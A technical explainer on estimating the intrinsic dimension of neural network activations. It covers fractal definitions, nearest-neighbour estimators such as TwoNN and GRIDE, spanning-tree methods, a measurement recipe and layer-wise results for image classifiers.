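# The intrinsic dimension of a neural network's hidden activity: how it is estimated and what a low value shows

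## What is the dimension of a network's hidden activity?

A neural network passes its input, such as an image or text, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. For one input, the list of all the activations in a layer is called the activation vector. If a layer has 1,000 units, this vector is a point in a space with 1,000 coordinates, and many inputs produce a cloud of points. The intrinsic dimension of the layer's activity is the number of independent continuous coordinates needed to locate a point within this cloud.

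Estimates of the intrinsic dimension are often far below the number of units. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports estimates for six language models with 768 to 2,048 units per layer. In all six, the estimate peaked at roughly 19 to 22, or 1 to 3% of the number of units per layer. Researchers dispute how accurate such figures are and what they mean, partly because "dimension" has several definitions, which agree for simple shapes but give different values for others.

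### One angle, a thousand units

Suppose that a layer has 1,000 units and that the direction of an arrow in a picture is the only thing about the input that affects them. The layer's ambient dimension is the number of units, 1,000. It depends on the network's design and is the same for any set of inputs.

As the arrow turns through a full circle, the activation vector moves through the space and returns to its starting point. If the activations change smoothly and no two angles give the same vector, the cloud is a closed curve. You need only the angle to locate a point on the curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

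The linear dimension is the number of straight directions over which the cloud's variance spreads, and it depends on the curve's shape in the space. If every unit's activation is a suitable weighted sum of the sine and cosine of the angle, the curve is a circle, which lies in a plane and has linear dimension 2. If each unit instead responds only to a narrow range of angles, and different units cover different ranges, the curve keeps turning into new directions as the arrow rotates, and its linear dimension can be in the hundreds. The intrinsic dimension is 1 in both cases, because the angle alone determines the point.

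Neuroscientists have found something similar in mice. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) reviews recordings from cells in the thalamus that track which way the head is facing. The activity lay on a ring, and position on the ring matched head direction. But the ring was bent and twisted, so its linear dimension, which the paper calls the embedding dimension, was much larger than one. This is a very clean case, and *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) cautions that other neural systems may not have such well-defined intrinsic dimensions.

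*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a language model. To predict line breaks in text of a fixed width, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track how many characters have passed since the last break. The researchers averaged the model's activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the 150 averages lie along a rippling curve. One variable, the count, parametrizes the curve, but six straight directions are needed to capture 95% of the variance. Their explanation is that a single straight direction would not keep different counts distinct enough, while a separate direction for every count would be wasteful. Averaging removes everything else that the activations depend on, such as which words are in the line, so the curve is one piece of structure within a cloud of activations that presumably has more dimensions.

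### The participation ratio

A common measure of linear dimension starts from the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of units varies together across inputs. Its eigenvalues, $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, are the variances of the cloud along a set of perpendicular directions, as many as there are units. The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

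$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $D$ of the eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly $D$. When the angles are evenly distributed, the flat circle has two equal eigenvalues, so its participation ratio is 2. If the curve instead has coordinates $\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta$ and so on up to $\cos 50\theta$ and $\sin 50\theta$, it has 100 equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 100, even though $\theta$ alone still describes it.

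The participation ratio runs from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to the ambient dimension, when the variance is the same in every direction. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) traces it to work by Bell and Dean in 1970. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count of the eigenvalues. The matrix's rank, a strict count of the nonzero eigenvalues, rises by one when another direction has even a tiny amount of variance, while the participation ratio barely changes. By their account, keeping as many of the highest-variance directions as the ratio indicates typically captures 70 to 80% of the variance.

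The participation ratio can also fall below the intrinsic dimension. If points are scattered evenly over a flat rectangular sheet ten times as long as it is wide, the variance along its length is 100 times the variance across it, so the participation ratio is $101^2/(100^2+1^2)$, or about 1.02. The intrinsic dimension is still 2, because it takes two coordinates to locate a point on the sheet. So the participation ratio does not bound the intrinsic dimension from above or below.

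### Dimension as an exponent

"The number of coordinates needed" is a clear definition of dimension for a ring or a sheet, but you can't measure that number directly, and the definition doesn't fit rough or broken-up sets. Mathematicians therefore use definitions based on how a count or a probability scales with distance. Any dimension defined this way is a fractal dimension, and it need not be a whole number. Four fractal dimensions matter for neural networks. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) defines the box-counting, correlation and Hausdorff dimensions, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) defines the pointwise dimension.

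For the box-counting dimension, cover the set with boxes of side $\varepsilon$ and let $N(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of boxes that will do. The dimension is the rate at which this number grows as the boxes shrink:

$$d_B = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\log N(\varepsilon)}{\log (1/\varepsilon)}$$

Halving the side of the boxes roughly doubles the number for a curve and quadruples it for a surface.

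The correlation dimension uses pairs of points. Draw two points at random from the distribution, and let $C(r)$ be the probability that they are closer together than $r$. Then

$$d_C = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log C(r)}{\log r}$$

The pointwise dimension belongs to a single location $x$, and it can differ from one part of the cloud to another. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the probability that a randomly drawn point lands within $r$ of $x$. Then

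$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

The nearest-neighbour estimators that researchers usually apply to networks aim at this quantity.

The Hausdorff dimension is the most general of the four and the hardest to compute. Cover the set $E$ with pieces $U_i$ of any shape, none wider than $\delta$. Raise the width of each piece to a power $s$, add up the results, and find the covering that makes the total as small as possible. Then let $\delta$ shrink to zero. If $s$ is too small the total grows to infinity, and if $s$ is too large it falls to zero. The Hausdorff dimension is the value of $s$ at which the switch happens:

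$$\dim_H(E) = \inf\Big\{ s \ge 0 : \lim_{\delta \to 0}\, \inf_{\{U_i\}} \sum_i (\operatorname{diam} U_i)^s = 0 \Big\}$$

These agree on a smooth surface. One example is a flat square with sides of length 1 in the 1,000-coordinate space, with points spread evenly over it.

- Covering it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ boxes, however many coordinates the surrounding space has, so the box-counting dimension is 2.
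- The points within $r$ of a given location fill a disc of area $\pi r^2$, which is also the probability of landing there. As $r$ shrinks, the constant $\pi$ stops mattering and the exponent is 2.
- Two random points are closer than $r$ with a probability of about $\pi r^2$, so the correlation dimension is 2 as well.
- Around $1/\delta^2$ pieces of width $\delta$ give a Hausdorff total of about $\delta^{s-2}$, which vanishes when $s$ is above 2 and blows up when $s$ is below 2.

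Bending the square smoothly doesn't change its dimension, because a small enough patch of a smooth surface is almost flat. Binnie and colleagues give the general result that on a smooth shape of dimension $d$, the box-counting, correlation and Hausdorff dimensions all equal $d$. For the correlation dimension, the points must also be spread over the shape with a density, so that they don't pile up on a smaller part of it.

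The standard example of a dimension that is not a whole number is the Cantor set. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and remove the middle third. Remove the middle third of each piece that is left, and carry on forever. After $i$ rounds there are $2^i$ intervals, each $3^{-i}$ long. Their total length, $(2/3)^i$, shrinks to nothing, which makes the set too sparse to be a line. Yet it has as many points as the whole interval, which seems like too many for dimension 0. Counting boxes of side $3^{-i}$ gives

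$$\frac{\log 2^i}{\log 3^i} = \frac{\log 2}{\log 3} \approx 0.631$$

The Hausdorff dimension and the pointwise dimension at every point of the set also have this value, as Hidaka and Kashyap (2018) point out in *Clustering by latent dimensions*. They drew 50,000 random points from the set, estimated the dimension from nearest-neighbour distances, and got 0.624.

These definitions can give different values for the same set. The fractions between 0 and 1 have a box-counting dimension of 1, because every box contains some of them, but a Hausdorff dimension of 0, because you can list them one by one and cover each with a vanishingly small piece. The correlation dimension depends on how densely the points fall in different places, and can be lower than the Hausdorff dimension but never higher.

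All four definitions also take a limit as distances go to zero, so any finite set of points has dimension 0 under each of them. Binnie and colleagues note that you can also thread a one-dimensional curve through any finite dataset if the curve winds enough. They conclude that intrinsic dimension belongs to the underlying set from which the data come, not to the dataset itself. An estimator has to infer it from the distances in a sample. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) shows how this can go wrong in a network. If a layer stretches one coordinate of the cloud by a large factor, the measured dimension can drop to one although the other coordinates are still there.

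### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a shape that looks like flat space when you zoom in far enough, as the ring and the sheet do. According to the manifold hypothesis, many datasets with a large number of coordinates, including images and text, lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions. Photographs of one face might vary with the angle of the head, the lighting and the expression, while almost all other combinations of pixel values look like static. Schulte and Rügamer report that many researchers credit this structure with part of deep learning's success, though the hypothesis is still debated. Since a hidden layer computes its activation vectors from the input, the hypothesis is one reason to expect that a layer's activity has few dimensions.

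A looser version replaces the single manifold with a collection of separate ones. According to Schulte and Rügamer, Brown and colleagues found in 2023 that this suits common image datasets better, because images of the same class seem to lie on one connected piece, different classes lie on different pieces, and the estimated dimension varies between classes. The pointwise dimension can differ from piece to piece. The Hausdorff dimension of the whole collection is that of its highest-dimensional piece, so a single number can leave out much of the variation between pieces.

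The intrinsic dimension of the raw data, the subject of the manifold hypothesis, describes the inputs before any layer has transformed them, so it differs from the dimension of the activations. Two other quantities share the name but describe the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. One is the number of independent directions in weight space that training needs to succeed. The other is the dimension of the path that the weights follow during training. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Birdal, Lou and colleagues, 2021) relates the dimension of this path to the gap between a network's errors on training data and on new data.

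### Counting the variables that a layer keeps

A summary statistic is a quantity computed from the input that keeps only some of its information. For example, if you flip a coin ten times and record only the number of heads, you reduce 1,024 possible sequences to eleven possible counts and lose the order of the flips.

For some questions this loses nothing. If the coin lands heads with probability $p$ on each flip, independently of the others, then a particular sequence with $h$ heads has probability $p^h(1-p)^{10-h}$. Only $h$ appears in the formula, so the order cannot help you work out $p$. The count is therefore a sufficient statistic for the coin's bias: it keeps everything in the data that is relevant to that question. In symbols, $T(x)$ is sufficient for $y$ if

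$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid T(x))$$

which is the form that *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) uses in its analysis of neural networks. Suppose that you began with no idea of the bias and treated all values as equally likely. The chance that the next flip is heads is then $(h+1)/12$, so after seven heads it is two thirds, whatever order they came in.

Whether a statistic is sufficient depends on the question. The head count is not sufficient for telling whether the last flip was heads, since seven heads in ten flips only makes that 70% likely. It is also not sufficient for telling whether the coin tends to repeat itself, because that depends on the order of the flips. The full sequence is sufficient for any question about the flips, but only because it is a copy of the data. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) makes this point about learned representations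 and turns to minimal sufficient statistics, which can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. The head count is a minimal sufficient statistic for the coin's bias.

A layer's activation vector is also a function of the input, and it may discard much of the input's information. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network is computing from its internal activity, would like to know which variables it preserves. They might use the intrinsic dimension to count these variables before identifying any of them. In the arrow example, the intrinsic dimension would correctly be one, while the participation ratio might be a hundred. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that, in the brain, the intrinsic dimension reflects the variables that the activity encodes, and the linear dimension reflects how neural circuits process them. One of the studies they review found an intrinsic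 dimension of about 3 in the activity of brain regions that mice use for navigation. Two of the dimensions matched the animal's position, and the third remained to be explained.

Researchers now use the measure in a similar way on language models. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, define it as the effective number of degrees of freedom needed to describe the data, and call it a common tool for probing how complex a model's representations are. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) acknowledges that the measure does not identify these degrees of freedom, and that tying them to features a person could interpret is an open problem. The measure also counts only variables that change continuously. For example, a layer that kept only the number of heads in ten coin flips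 would produce eleven separate points, which together have dimension 0.

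## How is a dimension estimated from a finite set of activations?

To estimate the intrinsic dimension of a layer, you run the network on $N$ inputs, record the $N$ activation vectors and measure the distances between them. The estimators below use only these distances, and all rely on how volume grows with radius. In $d$ dimensions, doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by $2^d$, so the ball should hold about $2^d$ times as many points. The estimators differ in which distances they use and in what they assume about the density of the points. Binnie and colleagues warn that there are many different methods of this kind and little guidance on how to use them reliably.

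### Counting close pairs

Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia published their method in 1983. They wanted to measure the dimension of strange attractors, the often fractal sets that the states of a chaotic system settle onto. As Grassberger (2007), in *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm*, explains, the method takes the definition of the correlation dimension and replaces the probability $C(r)$ with the share of pairs in the sample that are closer than $r$:

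$$\hat C(r) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \, \#\{\, i<j : \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert < r \,\}$$

If this share grows as $c\,r^d$, then $\log \hat C(r) = \log c + d \log r$. You can therefore estimate $d$ by plotting $\log \hat C(r)$ against $\log r$ for many values of $r$ and measuring the slope where the plot is straight. For example, 2,000 activation vectors form 1,999,000 pairs. If 500 pairs are closer than 0.1 and 4,000 are closer than 0.2, doubling $r$ multiplies the count by 8, so the estimated dimension is $\log 8 / \log 2 = 3$.

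The plot is rarely straight over the whole range of $r$. At large $r$ the curve flattens because almost every pair is already counted. Few pairs remain at small $r$, so the count is erratic. The definition takes $r$ to zero, where no pairs are left, and Grassberger calls the problem inherently ill-posed for this reason. One way to find the straight part is to fit a separate slope over each doubling of $r$, as the software manual page *Takens-Theiler estimator* describes, and look for a range where the slope hardly changes.

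The choice of range can determine the estimate. In 2004 Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, tried the method on 481 video frames of a rotating hand. The plot had two straight stretches, with slopes of 19.7 and 3.9. They dismissed the higher figure as unreasonable and defended an answer near 3, arguing that it takes several basis images to represent all the poses. But that argument is about linear dimension. If only the angle of the hand changes, the frames lie on a curve, and the intrinsic dimension is 1. Grassberger himself considers much of the literature that uses the method questionable, because he thinks its simplicity led authors to underestimate problems like these.

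The simplest version of the method compares every pair of vectors, so its running time grows with $N^2$. Ten thousand vectors need about 50 million distances. Since only the close pairs matter, Grassberger notes that you can sort the points into a grid of boxes and compare only points in neighbouring boxes. That works well for a few coordinates, but with thousands, each box has far too many neighbours.

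### Maximum likelihood from neighbour counts

You can also count the neighbours around one activation vector at a time, which estimates the pointwise dimension there. Levina and Bickel used a statistical model of how neighbours appear as a ball around the point grows, then found the dimension that makes the observed distances most probable.

Fix an activation vector $x$, and assume that the density of points is constant within a small radius $R$ of it. The expected number of neighbours within distance $t$ is then $c\,t^d$, where the constant $c$ combines the density with the volume of a ball of radius 1. As $t$ grows, new neighbours appear at a rate equal to the derivative of this:

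$$\lambda(t) = c\,d\,t^{\,d-1}$$

Levina and Bickel treat these appearances as a Poisson process, which means that the number of points in one shell around $x$ has no effect on the number in another. If $M$ neighbours lie within $R$, at distances $T_1, \dots, T_M$, the log-likelihood is

$$\mathcal L(c,d) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log\left(c\,d\,T_j^{\,d-1}\right) - c\,R^d$$

The sum is large when the model has a high rate at the distances where neighbours actually lie, and the last term subtracts the total number of neighbours that the model predicts. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $c\,R^d = M$, so the predicted total must match the observed one. Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives

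$$\frac{M}{d} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log T_j - c\,R^d \log R = 0$$

Substituting $M$ for $c\,R^d$ and rearranging, $M/d$ equals the sum of $\log(R/T_j)$. The unknown density has dropped out. In practice it is easier to fix the number of neighbours $k$ than the radius, so $R$ becomes the distance to the $k$th neighbour:

$$\hat d_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

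Suppose a point's five nearest neighbours are at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Dividing the largest distance by each of the other four and taking logarithms gives four numbers that add up to 1.378, so the estimated dimension is $4/1.378$, or about 2.9. If the distances were all between 0.9 and 1.0, the logarithms would be smaller and the estimate higher. This is because in many dimensions most of a ball's volume is close to its surface, and so are most of the points inside it.

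With so few neighbours the estimate is crude. Levina and Bickel point out that dividing by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ removes a bias, which lowers the estimate in this example to 2.2. The variance is then roughly $d^2/(k-3)$, so even with 20 neighbours the typical error at a single point is about a quarter of the true value. They therefore averaged the estimates over all points and over every $k$ from 10 to 20. In their test on 1,000 points from spheres of known dimension, the correlation dimension was slightly less biased than this average, but its standard deviation was at least ten times as large. Finding the nearest neighbours takes nearly all of the computing time.

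### Two neighbours per point

The derivation above requires a constant density out to the $k$th neighbour. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, reduced the neighbourhood to the smallest size that still works. Their estimator, TwoNN, uses only the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances from each point to its first and second nearest neighbours.

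You can derive how this ratio behaves in a few lines. Suppose that the second neighbour is at distance $r_2$. If the density is constant, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius $r_2$. The ratio is greater than some number $m$ exactly when the first neighbour lies within $r_2/m$ of the centre, and this inner ball takes up a fraction $m^{-d}$ of the volume. So

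$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}, \qquad f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-d-1} \quad (\mu \ge 1)$$

which is a Pareto distribution whose exponent is set by the dimension. Facco and colleagues get there by a longer route, through the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours. The density of the points does not appear in the result. On a curve, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points. In ten dimensions this happens for one point in 1,024.

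If you treat the ratios from different points as independent, the log-likelihood is $N \log d - (d+1)\sum_i \log \mu_i$, and its maximum is at

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mu_i}$$

For five points with ratios 1.1, 1.25, 1.6, 1.05 and 1.4, the natural logarithms of the ratios are 0.095, 0.223, 0.470, 0.049 and 0.336. These add up to 1.174, so the estimate is $5/1.174$, or about 4.3.

*The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) gives a version with $N-1$ in the numerator, which is unbiased if the assumptions hold. It yields 3.4 for the same five ratios, and the paper's formula gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 8.7, so five points provide only a very rough estimate. The standard error is about $d/\sqrt{N-2}$, or 1% of the dimension with 10,000 points. But this covers only random sampling error, so the interval can be very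 narrow and still miss the true value if the density varies too much between neighbours.

Facco and colleagues did not use the likelihood themselves. They fitted a straight line, as follows:

1. For each point, find $r_1$ and $r_2$ and compute $\mu$.
2. Sort the ratios from smallest to largest, and give the $i$th one the value $F = i/N$, the share of ratios that are no larger.
3. Since the Pareto law implies $-\log(1-F) = d\log\mu$, plot $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$.
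4. Discard the tenth of the points with the largest ratios, fit a line through the origin to the rest, and take its slope as the dimension.

The largest of the five ratios above must be excluded because its $F$ is 1, which makes the logarithm infinite. The line through the other four has a slope of 4.6.

Discarding the top tenth of the ratios matters most when the data contain outliers. Facco and colleagues drew 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions. Using all the points, they got an estimate of 6.05, because a few huge ratios tilted the line. Without the top tenth, they got 22.16. For points spread evenly through a 14-dimensional cube, discarding the top tenth barely changed the estimate, from 14.09 to 13.91.

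TwoNN is also fast. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied it to image classifiers and report that a desktop computer takes a few seconds to process about 10,000 points with 100,000 coordinates each. They also tested it on artificial data of known dimension placed in a 100,000-dimensional space, and the many coordinates did not noticeably reduce its accuracy. The estimator depends only on distances between points, which don't change when you add coordinates that never vary.

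### Neighbours k and 2k

A point's two nearest neighbours can be so close to it that their distances from it mostly reflect noise. Denti and colleagues therefore extended TwoNN to more distant neighbours. Their estimator, GRIDE (generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator), uses the ratio of a point's distances to any two of its neighbours. They recommend the $k$th and $2k$th, so that $\mu = r_{2k}/r_k$.

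Doimo (2022), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, gives the derivation step by step. Around each point, compare two volumes: the ball that reaches out to the $k$th neighbour, and the thick shell between the $k$th neighbour and the $2k$th. Each is made up of $k$ thinner shells, one per neighbour. At constant density the volumes of these thin shells are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. The ball and the thick shell are therefore independent too, and both follow the same gamma distribution, the distribution of a sum of $k$ such volumes. The volume of the thick shell divided by the volume of the ball is $\mu^d - 1$, and working out the distribution of this quotient leads to

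$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\;\mu^{(2k-1)d+1}}, \qquad \mu > 1$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a constant once you have chosen $k$. With $k=1$ this is the Pareto law again, so TwoNN is a special case of GRIDE.

The median ratio helps explain the formula. The volumes of the ball and the thick shell have the same distribution, so each is larger half the time. The median of $\mu^d$ is therefore 2 for any $k$, and the median ratio is $2^{1/d}$. As $k$ grows, the ratios cluster more tightly around this value. If they cluster near 1.19, meaning that you have to go about 19% further out to find twice as many neighbours, the dimension is about 4, because $1.19^4$ is about 2.

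For $N$ points the log-likelihood is

$$\mathcal L(d) = N\log d + (k-1)\sum_i \log(\mu_i^d - 1) - \big((2k-1)d+1\big)\sum_i \log\mu_i - N\log B(k,k)$$

and the estimate is the value of $d$ at which its derivative is zero:

$$\frac{N}{d} + (k-1)\sum_i \frac{\mu_i^d\log\mu_i}{\mu_i^d-1} - (2k-1)\sum_i\log\mu_i = 0$$

When $k$ is above 1, this equation has to be solved numerically. The log-likelihood is concave, so it has a single peak, which a computer can find by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Doimo starts with the interval from 0.001 to 1,000. The search took 0.28 seconds for 50,000 points.

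Levina and Bickel's estimator can also use larger neighbourhoods if you increase $k$, but it uses every distance up to the $k$th, while GRIDE uses two per point. Denti and colleagues argue that using fewer distances makes GRIDE's independence assumption more plausible, since the calculations for nearby points share fewer neighbours. GRIDE also takes less memory if you want estimates at many scales, because you only need to store the distances to neighbours 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

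Using more distant neighbours requires a stronger assumption, that density is roughly constant out to the $2k$th neighbour. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes a trade-off between this requirement and robustness to noise, and proposes a version of GRIDE that varies the neighbourhood size from point to point.

Other nearest-neighbour methods also use angles. Doimo timed several estimators on 50,000 small colour images, using a 12-core processor. GRIDE, TwoNN and the Levina-Bickel estimator each took about two minutes, nearly all of it spent computing distances. DANCo, which combines distances and angles, took 19 minutes, and ESS, which relies on angles, took 80 minutes.

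### The length of a spanning tree

Another approach estimates the dimension from how the whole cloud fills up as you add points. It uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of straight edges that connects all $N$ points with the smallest total length. The tree always has $N-1$ edges.

Imagine $N$ points scattered through a $d$-dimensional region of fixed size. Each has about $1/N$ of the volume to itself, so the typical gap between neighbours is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. The tree has about $N$ edges of roughly this length, and its total length therefore grows as

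$$L(N) \approx C\,N \cdot N^{-1/d} = C\,N^{(d-1)/d}$$

On a curve the exponent is zero, because extra points only divide the same length into shorter pieces. The exponent approaches 1 as the dimension increases. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) credit Costa and Hero with the precise version of this law, which holds for independent random points on a compact manifold. The density of the points and the shape of the manifold affect only the constant $C$.

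To use the law, draw random subsets of increasing size from the activation vectors, compute the tree for each, and fit a line to $\log L$ against $\log N$. If the slope is $m$, the dimension is

$$d = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

A slope of 0.75 gives a dimension of 4. In that case, 16 times as many points make the tree 8 times as long. When the dimension is high, a small error in the fitted slope changes the estimate a lot. For example, a slope of 0.95 gives a dimension of 20, while a slope of 0.96 gives 25.

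Persistent homology, which tracks the shape of data across scales, leads to the same estimator. It links every pair of points closer than some threshold and raises the threshold from zero. At first every point is its own cluster, then clusters merge until only one remains. The thresholds at which they merge are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, so their sum is the length of the tree. Mordacq and colleagues note that the dimension defined this way, the zero-dimensional persistent homology dimension, is equivalent to the spanning-tree dimension. Birdal and colleagues estimated it for the path of a network's weights during training.

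Mordacq and colleagues applied the estimator to image models, with 50,000 activation vectors for each. They used the Ripser software package to calculate distances, which takes up most of the estimator's running time. Running the model and the estimator together took from about 2 minutes for small models to 13 minutes for one with a billion parameters.

Mordacq and colleagues argue for the spanning tree partly with a simple example where the nearest-neighbour methods fail. They placed up to 200 points at even intervals along a helix, which is a curve and so has dimension 1. The spanning-tree estimate converged to 1, but the Levina-Bickel estimate did not, and TwoNN's went to infinity. A point on an evenly spaced curve has one neighbour on each side at almost the same distance, so the ratio of the two distances is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0. TwoNN divides by the sum of these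 logarithms. Activation vectors are unlikely to be this regular, but Mordacq and colleagues note that self-supervised training, in which a model learns from unlabelled images, makes points depend on one another, so it can also violate the methods' assumption that points are independent.

### Which methods need a locally constant density?

The Grassberger-Procaccia method is a fractal estimator in the strict sense. It applies the definition of the correlation dimension, which holds for any distribution of points whether or not they lie on a manifold, to a finite sample. The spanning-tree dimension is also a scaling exponent defined for any bounded set, although Costa and Hero's law covers only manifolds.

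The Levina-Bickel estimator, TwoNN and GRIDE come from a statistical model instead. In this model the cloud is flat around each point and has a constant density out to the furthest neighbour in use. The methods compare as follows:

| Estimator | Distances used | Density must be roughly constant out to |
|---|---|---|
| Grassberger-Procaccia | all pairs closer than $r$, for a range of $r$ | no requirement |
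| Levina-Bickel | from each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours | the $k$th neighbour |
| TwoNN | from each point to its first and second neighbours | the second neighbour |
| GRIDE | from each point to its $k$th and $2k$th neighbours | the $2k$th neighbour |
| Spanning tree | the edges of the tree, for several sample sizes | no requirement |

A fractal such as the Cantor set has gaps at every scale, so its density is not constant in any neighbourhood. Even so, Hidaka and Kashyap's nearest-neighbour estimate for the Cantor set was only about 1% too low. The estimate can evidently be accurate without locally constant density, as long as the number of neighbours grows roughly as a power of the distance.

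The model-based estimators can also return a fraction for a smooth manifold, because they fit $d$ as a real number. The 4.3 in the TwoNN example could easily have come from a four- or five-dimensional surface. So a fractional estimate for a layer is not evidence that its activity is fractal.

### Why rescaling a layer changes nothing

Activations in one layer may be far larger than in another. If you multiply every activation in a layer by 10, every distance grows by the same factor. The ratios $r_2/r_1$, $r_{2k}/r_k$ and $T_k/T_j$ stay the same, and so do the estimates from TwoNN, GRIDE and the Levina-Bickel formula. You can therefore compare estimates across layers without first putting the activations on a common scale.

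The other two methods can still give the same estimate. The Grassberger-Procaccia plot shifts sideways by $\log 10$ and keeps its shape, so the slope is the same if you shift the fitting range with it. A range fixed in advance, say from 0.1 to 0.2, would cover a different part of the curve. The spanning tree becomes 10 times as long for every sample size, which raises the line without changing its slope.

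All of this applies only when the whole layer is multiplied by one number. If you rescale each unit separately, for example to give all units the same variance, some distances grow more than others, and a point's nearest neighbour may change. This rescaling is smooth and invertible, so it doesn't change the true dimension, but it can change an estimate from a finite sample. Dividing each activation vector by its own length also changes the ratios, and it removes one dimension from the cloud if the lengths varied independently of the directions.

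### A recipe for one layer

The following procedure combines the methods above for a single layer of a trained network.

1. **Decide what counts as a point.** For an image network, you can flatten all of a layer's activations for one image into a single vector. Ansuini and colleagues did this at pooling layers and fully connected layers, and after each block of the networks known as ResNets. A language model has a separate activation vector for each token, a word or piece of a word, so choose one position per text. If you take many tokens from the same text, some may be close together only because they share a context. Grassberger describes a similar problem with measurements taken in quick succession, which he says has often led to false claims of low dimension.

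2. **Collect the activations.** Run several thousand inputs through the network and save the layer's output as a table with one row per input and one column per unit. The open-source library TransformerLens can record the activations of language models, and *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025), which estimates dimensions at successive stages of training, cites it together with Hugging Face's Transformers library. For image models, Mordacq and colleagues loaded many of their networks from the library timm.

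3. **Remove exact duplicates.** If two rows are identical, the distance to the nearest neighbour is zero and the ratio is infinite or undefined. Leave the columns as they are, unless you have a reason to weight the units differently.

4. **Run TwoNN.** The Python package DADApy and the R package intRinsic both include it, and Denti and colleagues used the two packages for their own experiments. Plot $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$ as well. If the points bend away from a straight line well before the top tenth, the Pareto law does not fit, and the slope is hard to interpret as a dimension.

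5. **Run GRIDE with $k$ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.** Both packages can do this, and *intRinsic* (2021) describes a function, `gride_evolution()`, for following the estimate as the neighbourhood grows. Plot the estimate against $k$ and look for a plateau. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* chooses $k$ from a range where the estimate is stable. *Triple Phase Transitions* instead takes the $k$ at which the average over all layers levels off at its maximum, which can lead to a different $k$ and a different figure for the same layer.

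6. **Check the fit at the chosen $k$.** Doimo suggests plotting the cumulative distribution of the observed ratios next to the one that GRIDE's formula predicts. This is a check by eye, but it can rule out an estimate that is plainly wrong. It is most useful at large $k$, where the confidence interval becomes very narrow just as the assumption of constant density becomes less realistic.

7. **Compare with a spanning tree.** Use Ripser, or any program that computes minimum spanning trees, on random subsets of the same table, and convert the slope into a dimension. This estimate doesn't depend on a locally constant density, so a large disagreement with GRIDE is a reason to suspect that assumption, or the sample size.

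8. **Record the settings with the result.** Note the layer and its number of units, the number of inputs and where they came from, how you formed each vector, the estimator, and the value of $k$ or the range of the fit. Give the estimates at the other values of $k$ too, so that readers can see how wide the plateau was.

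## What has been found in image networks?

In 2019 Ansuini and colleagues published the first systematic layer-by-layer estimates of intrinsic dimension for large image classifiers, and later studies have mostly tested or extended their results. They examined 14 convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The networks were AlexNet, eight versions of VGG with 11 to 19 layers, and five versions of ResNet with 18 to 152 layers. All 14 had learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, into about 1,000 categories.

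### The rise and fall across layers

Ansuini and colleagues took 500 photographs from each of seven ImageNet categories: koalas, butterflies and five breeds of dog. They ran TwoNN on each category separately at selected layers and averaged the seven results. The estimated dimension rose over the first layers, reached a peak or plateau, and then fell towards the output, where it was often around ten. In the VGG and ResNet families, the peak was between 100 and 120 and came 20 to 40% of the way through the network. AlexNet's rise was smaller.

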